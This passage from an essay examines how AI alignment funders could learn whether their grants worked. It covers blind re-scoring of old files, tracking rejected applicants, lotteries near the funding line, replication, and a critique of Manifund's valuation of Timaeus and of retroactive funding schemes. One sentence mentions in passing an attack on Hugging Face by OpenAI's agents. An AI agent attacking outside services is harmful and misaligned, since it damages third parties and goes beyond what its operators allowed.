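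Funding has grown so fast that little of it is old enough to evaluate. If a reviewer at the end of 2026 allowed two years for results, as Sempere did, only the 2024 grants would qualify, and they make up about 11% of the money Coefficient Giving will have committed from 2024 through 2026.

Coefficient Giving has also shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. It is moving faster because AI may transform the world within a few years, and money that arrives after that may be useless. Organisations also need time to hire and expand, so Coefficient Giving thinks a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years. These are good reasons to decide quickly, but a funder that investigates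 less before making grants has more reason to review the results and learn from them.

### Cost, privacy and candour

Among the reviews described here, only Sempere's assessed a fund's grants one by one, and most of that review remains private. Manifund has written about regrants it considers successful, and Giving What We Can examined how funders make decisions. Coefficient Giving's two accounts from 2026 describe promising grantees and how its giving has grown, but don't report how its AI grants turned out as a whole.

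The most common explanation is a lack of money and, especially, staff time. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave up detailed reports for the same reason. Commenters on the video-game dispute suggested spending 2% to 8% of a fund's budget on evaluation. One estimated that 2% of a $1 million annual budget would provide $60,000 over three years, enough for a competent outsider to review those years' grants in four to six months. For a funder the size of Coefficient Giving, 2% would be about $20 million a year, so money is not the obstacle. It may be harder to find people who understand the research, have no ties to the grantees and aren't already making grants or doing research.

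Privacy is a more serious reason. Sempere kept the full review private because researchers who had produced nothing might feel bad about a public verdict, and other people might treat them worse, even though most had probably taken reasonable risks. A quick review will also contain mistakes, which could disproportionately harm the person reviewed. Bergal thought letting some grantees stay anonymous had brought the fund better opportunities. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 11% of its funding went to grants it didn't report publicly, which even a diligent outsider would have missed.

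Alexander's review of his own programme shows that privacy needn't prevent publication. Most of his grantees sent updates, including some who admitted that little had come of the money.

Public reviews also tend to be more favorable than private ones. In almost every case where Giving What We Can's researchers could see Longview's internal reasoning, it included possible downsides or arguments against the grant, but the fund's public reports left these out. Townsend puts much of the blame on Giving What We Can, which had written the reports, and recommends that Longview be more even-handed now that it writes its own.

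## Ways for alignment funders to learn sooner

Public reviews of alignment grants are rare, and Sempere's came at least two years after the grants were paid. Funders can learn some things faster. Some checks take only weeks because they test the funder's judgement rather than the research. Others take two or three years, still much sooner than anyone will know whether the research helped to prevent a disaster.

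The table gives rough figures for five checks:

| Check | First useful answer | Cases needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders re-score old files | Weeks | About 60 files | About $50,000 |
| Follow rejected applicants | One year | About 200 applicants | Most of one person's time |
| Fund some proposals by lot | Two to three years | About 75 winners and 75 losers | Some slightly worse choices |
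| Track replication and use | Months for replication, years for use | About 25 results | Perhaps $15,000 per replication |
| Compare grantmakers | Many years | About 340 grants each | Very little |

### Blind re-scoring

In blind re-scoring, a funder's staff take a mix of old funded and rejected applications, remove the names and anything added later, and ask outsiders which ones they would have funded. This tests whether other informed people with the same information would have made the same choices.

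In ordinary science, different reviewers would often fund different grants. In *Research Funding*, Fang and Casadevall (2016) cite an analysis concluding that 59% of the grants funded by Australia's medical research council could have missed out because of random variation in reviewers' scores. They also cite a Canadian study in which relying on two main reviewers made decisions considerably more random than having all 11 panel members assess each application.

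Suppose a funder picks 60 old files, half of them funded, and asks outsiders to choose the best 30. If they agree with the funder on 42 files, or 70%, compared with about 50% for random choices, the funder could be fairly sure that its choices weren't arbitrary, because the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. With three readers per file, two hours per reading and $150 an hour, the exercise would cost $54,000.

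But outsiders who agree with a funder may not be right, because they may have learned the subject from the same people and share the funder's mistakes. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. In a May 2026 discussion in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun praised researchers who had taken risks on ambitious safety work that hadn't succeeded. Braun had planned to list examples but felt uncomfortable choosing whom to include without a more thorough analysis.

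Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that the Alignment Research Center's work on alignment theory had been worth trying. He thought mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how AI models compute their answers, had probably been bad for the field because the people doing it could have done something better. Many funders have backed interpretability. Two sensible panels could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same application, so a funder should look at each reviewer's score as well as the average.

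Finding readers may be harder than paying them. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. Many of them will know the applicants, and anyone in the field would recognise Timaeus from its proposal even with the names removed. Readers can at least say afterwards which files they recognised, so that the funder can analyse those separately. An AI model could serve as an extra reader if its training data ends before the decision, since the data won't include the project's outcome, though an old model's judgments may be poor.

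### Following rejected applicants

Re-scoring can show that a rejection was odd, but to learn whether the rejection mattered, the funder has to find out what the applicant did next. The funder can look up rejected applicants once a year and send them a short survey. More of them will probably reply if the application form asked them to agree to this.

Funders would learn most from finding out how many rejected projects went ahead anyway. If 60% of the applicants who narrowly missed a grant found the money elsewhere, many of the funder's weaker grants probably made little difference. Two hundred replies would give that percentage to within about seven points, but would be much less useful for finding missed hits. If one rejected proposal in 200 becomes a hit, there is a 37% chance that a group of 200 contains none.

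If a funder rejects a project that later succeeds with another funder's money, the world loses only some time. More is lost when a good project never happens, and no search can show what it would have achieved.

Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that when it looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few "excellent, shovel-ready" grants. This is some evidence that it wasn't overlooking many finished proposals, but weaker evidence about whether it was missing ideas that needed money before anyone could write a good proposal.

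Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, describe how a funder can keep missing the same kind of idea. One researcher wants to know how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers, but has no dataset and no agreed measure of success. Another proposes to study a popular English-language system and already has preliminary results. A panel could reasonably call the second project more feasible. If panels keep choosing on that basis, the lack of earlier research on the first language will keep new research on it from being funded.

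Alignment has many questions of the first sort. A funder should therefore record whether it rejected a proposal because the question wasn't worth answering or because the applicant wasn't ready. If most applicants it rejected as not ready never become ready, the funder has a reason to try small preparatory grants.

### A lottery near the funding line

Rejected applicants differ from successful ones, so comparing the two groups can't fully show the effect of the funding. Funders can remove this problem by drawing lots among proposals near the funding line, where staff have little idea which are better.

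Fang and Casadevall proposed a lottery of this kind for NIH. Reviewers would identify the strongest applications, and NIH would choose the winners from these at random. They had reanalysed grants that scored in the best 20% and found that scores within this group predicted later publications barely better than chance. Their case rests on this weakness in the existing system rather than on a trial of a lottery. Austria's 1000 Ideas programme already chooses some of its winners by lottery.

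Suppose an alignment funder has 80 proposals close to the funding cutoff and money for 40. It picks 40 winners by lottery, then checks all 80 projects two years later, for example by asking whether another research group has used something the project produced. If this is true of 50% of the winners and 30% of the losers, the funder needs about 73 of each to detect the difference, by the standard used earlier for hit rates, so two annual rounds would be enough.

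A lottery would also let a funder test forecasts of its grants' effects. FutureSearch predicted how 18 AI safety projects would do with and without a donation, but only one of the two forecasts for each project can be checked, because the project either gets the donation or doesn't. With a lottery, the funder can compare the average predicted difference with the actual difference between winners and losers. If staff expected the grants to raise the success rate from 20% to 60%, but 45% of losers and 55% of winners succeeded, they greatly overestimated the grants' effect.

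With a lottery, the funder loses whatever value staff would have added by choosing the grants. Suppose staff could have picked a set of 40 grants that was 10% better than a random set. If those 40 grants make up a fifth of the year's money, the lottery lowers the portfolio's value by at most about 2%, and probably less, because grants near the funding cutoff tend to be the weakest.

A lottery shares two limits with near-miss studies. Funders learn little from it about grants well above the line, and losers may find other funders. Before the draw, staff should remove any proposal that a reviewer thinks could do serious harm, because chance shouldn't decide whether a dangerous project goes ahead.

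### Replication and use

The checks above test the funder more than the research. The quickest way to test the research is to pay another team to repeat it. Many alignment experiments need only code, an AI model and computer time, so they can often be repeated within weeks. If a funder had 25 randomly chosen results repeated and 18 held up, the true share of reliable results would probably be between 54% and 90%. That range is wide, but a sample this size would still reveal a serious problem.

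A result can be correct and still be useless, so the funder also needs to know who uses it. Use comes in degrees:

1. Another group builds on the result in its own research.
2. An AI company or a government uses it routinely.
3. Its use changes a decision, such as whether to release a model.

Only the last is close to an outcome, and funders seldom report it. Researchers widely use the hazardous-knowledge questions that Manifund's regrantor paid for, and that use belongs at the first level. Coefficient Giving mentions that Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. This is good evidence that people trust Redwood's expertise when something goes wrong. To show that Redwood's research had changed a decision, someone would have to find out what OpenAI did differently because of it.

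Once a year, a funder could contact the people at companies and government institutes who are supposed to be using its grantees' work and ask what they would have done without it. The answers will sometimes be confidential, or polite rather than candid, but it would be useful to learn, for example, that a team would have built the same thing itself a month later.

Adoption can overstate or understate the value of alignment research. Companies adopt methods that improve their products, as they did with training on people's judgements, so wide use can accompany faster progress in capabilities. They may also ignore an effective safety measure because it is expensive. Nobody seems to have measured how often alignment grants lead to use at the second or third level, so a funder that started counting would at first have nothing to compare its figures with.

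### Comparing grantmakers

Some funders divide their money among individuals, which should make it possible to see who chooses best. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grants mainly on behalf of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gives "speculators" their own budgets for quick grants. According to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, the programme began in 2022 with about 20 speculators and around $4 million. By early 2025 it had about 40, with a combined budget of roughly $20 million.

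A typical budget is $400,000, enough for eight grants of $50,000. If all 40 speculators were equally good and each grant had a 10% chance of becoming a hit, about 17 speculators would have no hits, and one or two would have three or more. The latter would look brilliant, and a funder that gave them much bigger budgets would be rewarding luck.

Professional investors have a similar problem, even though they have far more data. Fang and Casadevall cite a study of 2,862 investment funds in which only two stayed in the top quarter for five successive years. If rankings were random, we would expect about 2.8 funds to do so (2,862 ÷ 4⁵).

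Grantmakers with separate budgets see different proposals, so one may do better because more good researchers happen to ask them for money. It would be fairer to have them all make a forecast for each of the same 50 proposals before anyone decides what to fund. The funder could then compare their Brier scores and learn within a year or two who predicts ordinary results better, though not who is best at finding hits.

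Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026, could provide some of this evidence. Its evaluators recommend grants from a shared pool of applications, and donors decide whose recommendations to follow. The platform gives donors records of the evaluators' discussions to help them learn whose advice is good. However, evaluators earn 2% of the money that donors allocate through them, which rewards them for being persuasive as well as for being right.

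### What Timaeus was "worth"

Alignment funders have few hits to count, so they might judge early grants by how much funding the projects attract later. If a large funder pays far more for a project than its first donors did, those donors may have chosen well. Manifund's valuation of Timaeus is the most detailed example of this approach.

Manifund (2026) starts with the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, of which Manifund's regrantors gave $143,000. It then takes the $160 million that Coefficient Giving granted to Resolution in 2026 and credits 20% of it, or $32 million, to Timaeus:

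$32 million ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

Multiplying $143,000 by 53 gives the $7.6 million that Manifund compares with its whole regranting budget of $5.2 million.

The 20% is a guess. Manifund says that roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and the other half from the UK's AI Security Institute. It chose a lower share in case Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, deserved much of the credit. The result is directly proportional to that choice:

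| Share credited to Timaeus | Growth since 2023 | "Value" of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13-fold | $1.9 million |
| 10% | 27-fold | $3.8 million |
| 20% | 53-fold | $7.6 million |
| 50% | 133-fold | $19.1 million |

The grant "pays back" the regranting budget only if the share is at least 13.6%. I don't know of any evidence that could show whether the share is that high.

Manifund also assumes that Timaeus sold the same amount of "impact equity" every year. This lets it treat growth in yearly fundraising as growth in the value of the whole organisation. But when a company sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller percentage of it. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself each year, the 2023 donors would have kept 0.8³, or 51%, of their original stake by the end of 2026. The value of their stake would have grown 27-fold, and Manifund's stake would be worth $3.9 million, less than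 its budget.

Grant size also depends on the funder's budget. Coefficient Giving's commitments in this area have grown about sixfold since 2024. The Resolution grant was at most 16% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, and 16% of its 2024 commitments would have been $27 million. With a grant of that size, the growth would have been ninefold instead of 53-fold, even if the research were equally good.

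Future prices may depend on the stock market. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that the next wave of money depended on two stock-market listings. If AI shares rise, donors will have more to give and early grants will seem wiser, whereas a crash would make the same grants seem worse.

Even a perfectly stable price would measure the wrong thing, because the $160 million is a cost that reflects one funder's opinion, not a benefit. A share price is also an opinion, but the company later makes profits or doesn't, and investors who were wrong lose money. Grants have no equivalent test. Suppose a researcher solved an important alignment problem alone for $50,000 and then retired. Manifund's method would value that grant at nothing, because the researcher never received more funding.

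There isn't much of a market either, because the money can be concentrated in one funder. *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a record in Manifund's public grants database, lists 11 funders and almost $26 million in grants, but 89% of the money came from Coefficient Giving. The total therefore mostly reflects one organisation's view rather than a broad consensus.

Coefficient Giving's later funding is some evidence that Timaeus's work is good, because people there know the field and looked at the work before they paid. But Manifund says that Timaeus could be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure, and the best result in a large group is always partly due to luck. Funders would learn more by valuing every Manifund regrant from 2023 by the same rule, including those that come out at zero, and comparing the total with that of another funder's 2023 grants, valued the same way.

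### Paying early funders back

Investors who back a good company early can sell their shares, but donors get nothing back, so each donor has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Manifund calls this "funder chicken". Retroactive funding is meant to solve this by paying a project or its early backers after the project has succeeded. It could also help a funder learn, because grantmakers who chose well would end up with more money to give.

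SFF's speculation grants work on a similar principle. A speculator can approve a grant as little as a week after a request, without waiting for SFF's next funding round. In that round, a panel judges how valuable the speculators' grants were, and SFF adjusts their budgets. SFF gives the example of Alice:

- Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute, which leaves her $150,000.
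- The panel values the grant at $33,000, on a scale where the best dollar in the round is worth $1.
- Tallinn decides how much to add to all the speculators' budgets together. Here it is three times the total value of their grants on that scale, so Alice gets 3 × $33,000 = $99,000.
- Her new budget is $249,000.

Alice never receives any of this money, and the Beta Institute isn't paid twice. If the panel recommends $120,000 for the institute, it gets the remaining $70,000. If the panel recommends nothing, the institute keeps the $50,000, but Alice's budget isn't replenished.

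Lightcone Commons has a simpler system. Donors can give people they trust a budget for immediate grants. If one of these people gives a project $10,000 and the next quarterly round awards the project money, the $10,000 goes back into that person's budget. A commenter on Manifund's post understood the default to be repaying the budget without increasing it. Donors can still increase the budgets of people who did well.

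Both systems settle within months, before most research has produced anything, so the panel is mostly judging a plan for the second time. An early backer can be repaid even if the project never succeeds. SFF tells speculators that the best way to increase their budgets is to make grants that the next round will value highly.

Suppose a grantmaker with $50,000 to spend under the Lightcone system is choosing between two projects. One has a 90% chance of getting at least that much in the next round. The other is stranger and has only a 20% chance, but the grantmaker thinks it would do five times as much good. The expected repayment is $45,000 for the first and $10,000 for the second, so a grantmaker who wants to keep a large budget will choose the first, even though it would probably have been funded a few months later anyway and the second might never start without the grant.

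Those few months could still be valuable. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, told Manifund that its early support let the group start months sooner. Manifund also cites a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates its research, so a three-month delay in safety work could matter a great deal. Repayment also removes a funder's incentive to hold back when another funder seems likely to step in. One commenter remembered reading that SFF's grantmakers were less likely to fund a project if they thought Coefficient Giving would.

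So these systems reward speed and skill at predicting what a panel will value, which is the same as finding good work only when the panel is right. SFF has some protection against the worst results. It ignores Alice's own opinions if she also sits on the panel, speculators don't know in advance who will be on it, and they can spend their budgets on things the panel is unlikely to value. But with so few grantmakers in the field, it can't be very hard to guess what the others will like.

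A funder that wanted to reward good work directly could decide half of the reward for each grant at the next round and the other half two or three years later. The second panel would judge what the project had produced, without seeing the first panel's verdict. It should also consider projects that no large funder picked up, because the only backer of a good idea deserves more credit than the first of several. The second verdict would still be an opinion, though one about finished work, and grantmakers would have less to spend while they waited for it.

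### A plan for 200 grants a year

A hypothetical funder receives 1,000 applications each January and makes 200 grants averaging $100,000. Five grantmakers choose 160 of the grants, and the funder picks the other 40 by lottery from 80 proposals near the funding cutoff.

Besides the reasons and forecasts described earlier, it should record these things at the start:

- for all 80 proposals in the lottery, the chance of success with the grant and without it
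- for rejected proposals, whether the problem was the question or the applicant's readiness
- a copy of each file that nobody can edit later
- every applicant's agreement to answer two short surveys.

Each year the funder would spend $54,000 on blind re-scoring, about $150,000 on someone to follow up applicants, and $150,000 on repeating ten results. The total is about $354,000, or 1.8% of its $20 million budget.

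| Time since the first round | What it could know | What it could not know |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Whether outsiders agree with its choices, and how many rejected projects went ahead anyway | Whether the research is any good |
| Three years | Whether grants near the line make a large difference, and roughly how many results hold up | Which grantmaker finds the most hits |
| Five years | Whether those grants make a moderate difference, and which results companies and governments use | Its hit rate with any precision, or whether it has made a catastrophe less likely |

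In the first year the funder would learn mostly about itself. If it made 200 one-year forecasts and gave every event a 70% chance, it could estimate how often such events happen to within about six percentage points, and so check whether 70% was right. In practice its forecasts would be spread over many probabilities, so it could detect only large errors. It would also know how late its projects were running. If outsiders agreed with its choices barely more often than expected by chance, it could change how it reads proposals before the second round.

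After three years, the funder would have two-year results from two lottery rounds, with 80 winners and 80 losers, enough to notice if a grant raised the success rate from 30% to 50%. If it sees no difference, it should consider making fewer, larger grants, or looking for applicants other funders won't support. By then it would also have repeated up to 30 results, and it could sort its failures to see whether the same oversight recurred.

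After five years, four rounds would have two-year results, and the lottery could detect a rise from 30% to about 44%. The funder would have made 1,000 grants, and 600 of them would be at least three years old. If its true hit rate were 1%, it would expect six hits among those 600, but anything from two to 11 would be unsurprising. Nine hits would be compatible with a true rate of either 1% or 2%. Each grantmaker would have chosen only about 160 grants, too few to compare the grantmakers' hit rates.

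### Is AI moving too fast for this?

A funder might reply that a five-year timescale is useless when AI could transform the world in two or three years, and that its few experts could spend their time making more grants instead of studying old ones. Coefficient Giving is already short of staff time, and one of its teams plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years.

The objection is strong against parts of the plan. Suppose a funder spends 2% of its annual budget on learning for three years, and what it learns makes its grants 5% better from the fourth year on. The learning costs 6% of one year's budget. If grants stay useful for ten years from the start, the funder gains 35% of a year's budget, so a 17% chance of having that long would justify the cost. If they stay useful for only five years, it gains 10%, and the chance would have to be 60%. If later grants are worth only half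 as much as today's, the required chance of having ten years rises to 34%, and the five-year gain would be less than the cost even if the five years were certain.

A funder that is confident of having less than three years should therefore drop the slow checks. It should probably keep blind re-scoring, which costs about a quarter of 1% of the budget in this example and could improve the next round. But few funders are that confident. Coefficient Giving thinks most of its AI work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes longer, and its other AI teams hedge across different dates, so keeping some slow checks would be consistent with its approach.

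Grantmakers have also been discussing what would happen if progress stalled. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) lists questions for a strategy summit in October, with comments from about five people. The first question is how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude's answer was 10%, but said they would have guessed higher.

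Chen suspects that the main AI safety donors have much of their wealth invested in AI, so a crash would probably leave the field with less money and more time. Both would make it more valuable to know which grants had worked. A commenter suggested that funding might be worth much less after a crash, presumably because the danger would be further off. In that case, knowing which grants had worked would be less valuable too. But a funder whose budget had halved would still have to decide which grantees to keep.

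Another of Chen's commenters said that AI systems are now superhuman at forecasting. If so, they may soon predict the results of grants better than any grantmaker, and a funder may not need to spend years finding out which of its staff have good judgement. The funder would still need to define success and record results to check whether AI systems forecast grants well. But if AI systems do most alignment research in three years, lessons from that record about which first-time researchers to support may no longer apply.

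Lessons from the FTX Future Fund's regranting would have been useful recently. In 2022 the fund gave many individuals budgets for quick grants, and it collapsed along with FTX that November. Four years later, in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) suspected that a similar period of "freewheeling regranting" had begun, and had to ask other forum users which of the 2022 grants had done the most harm.
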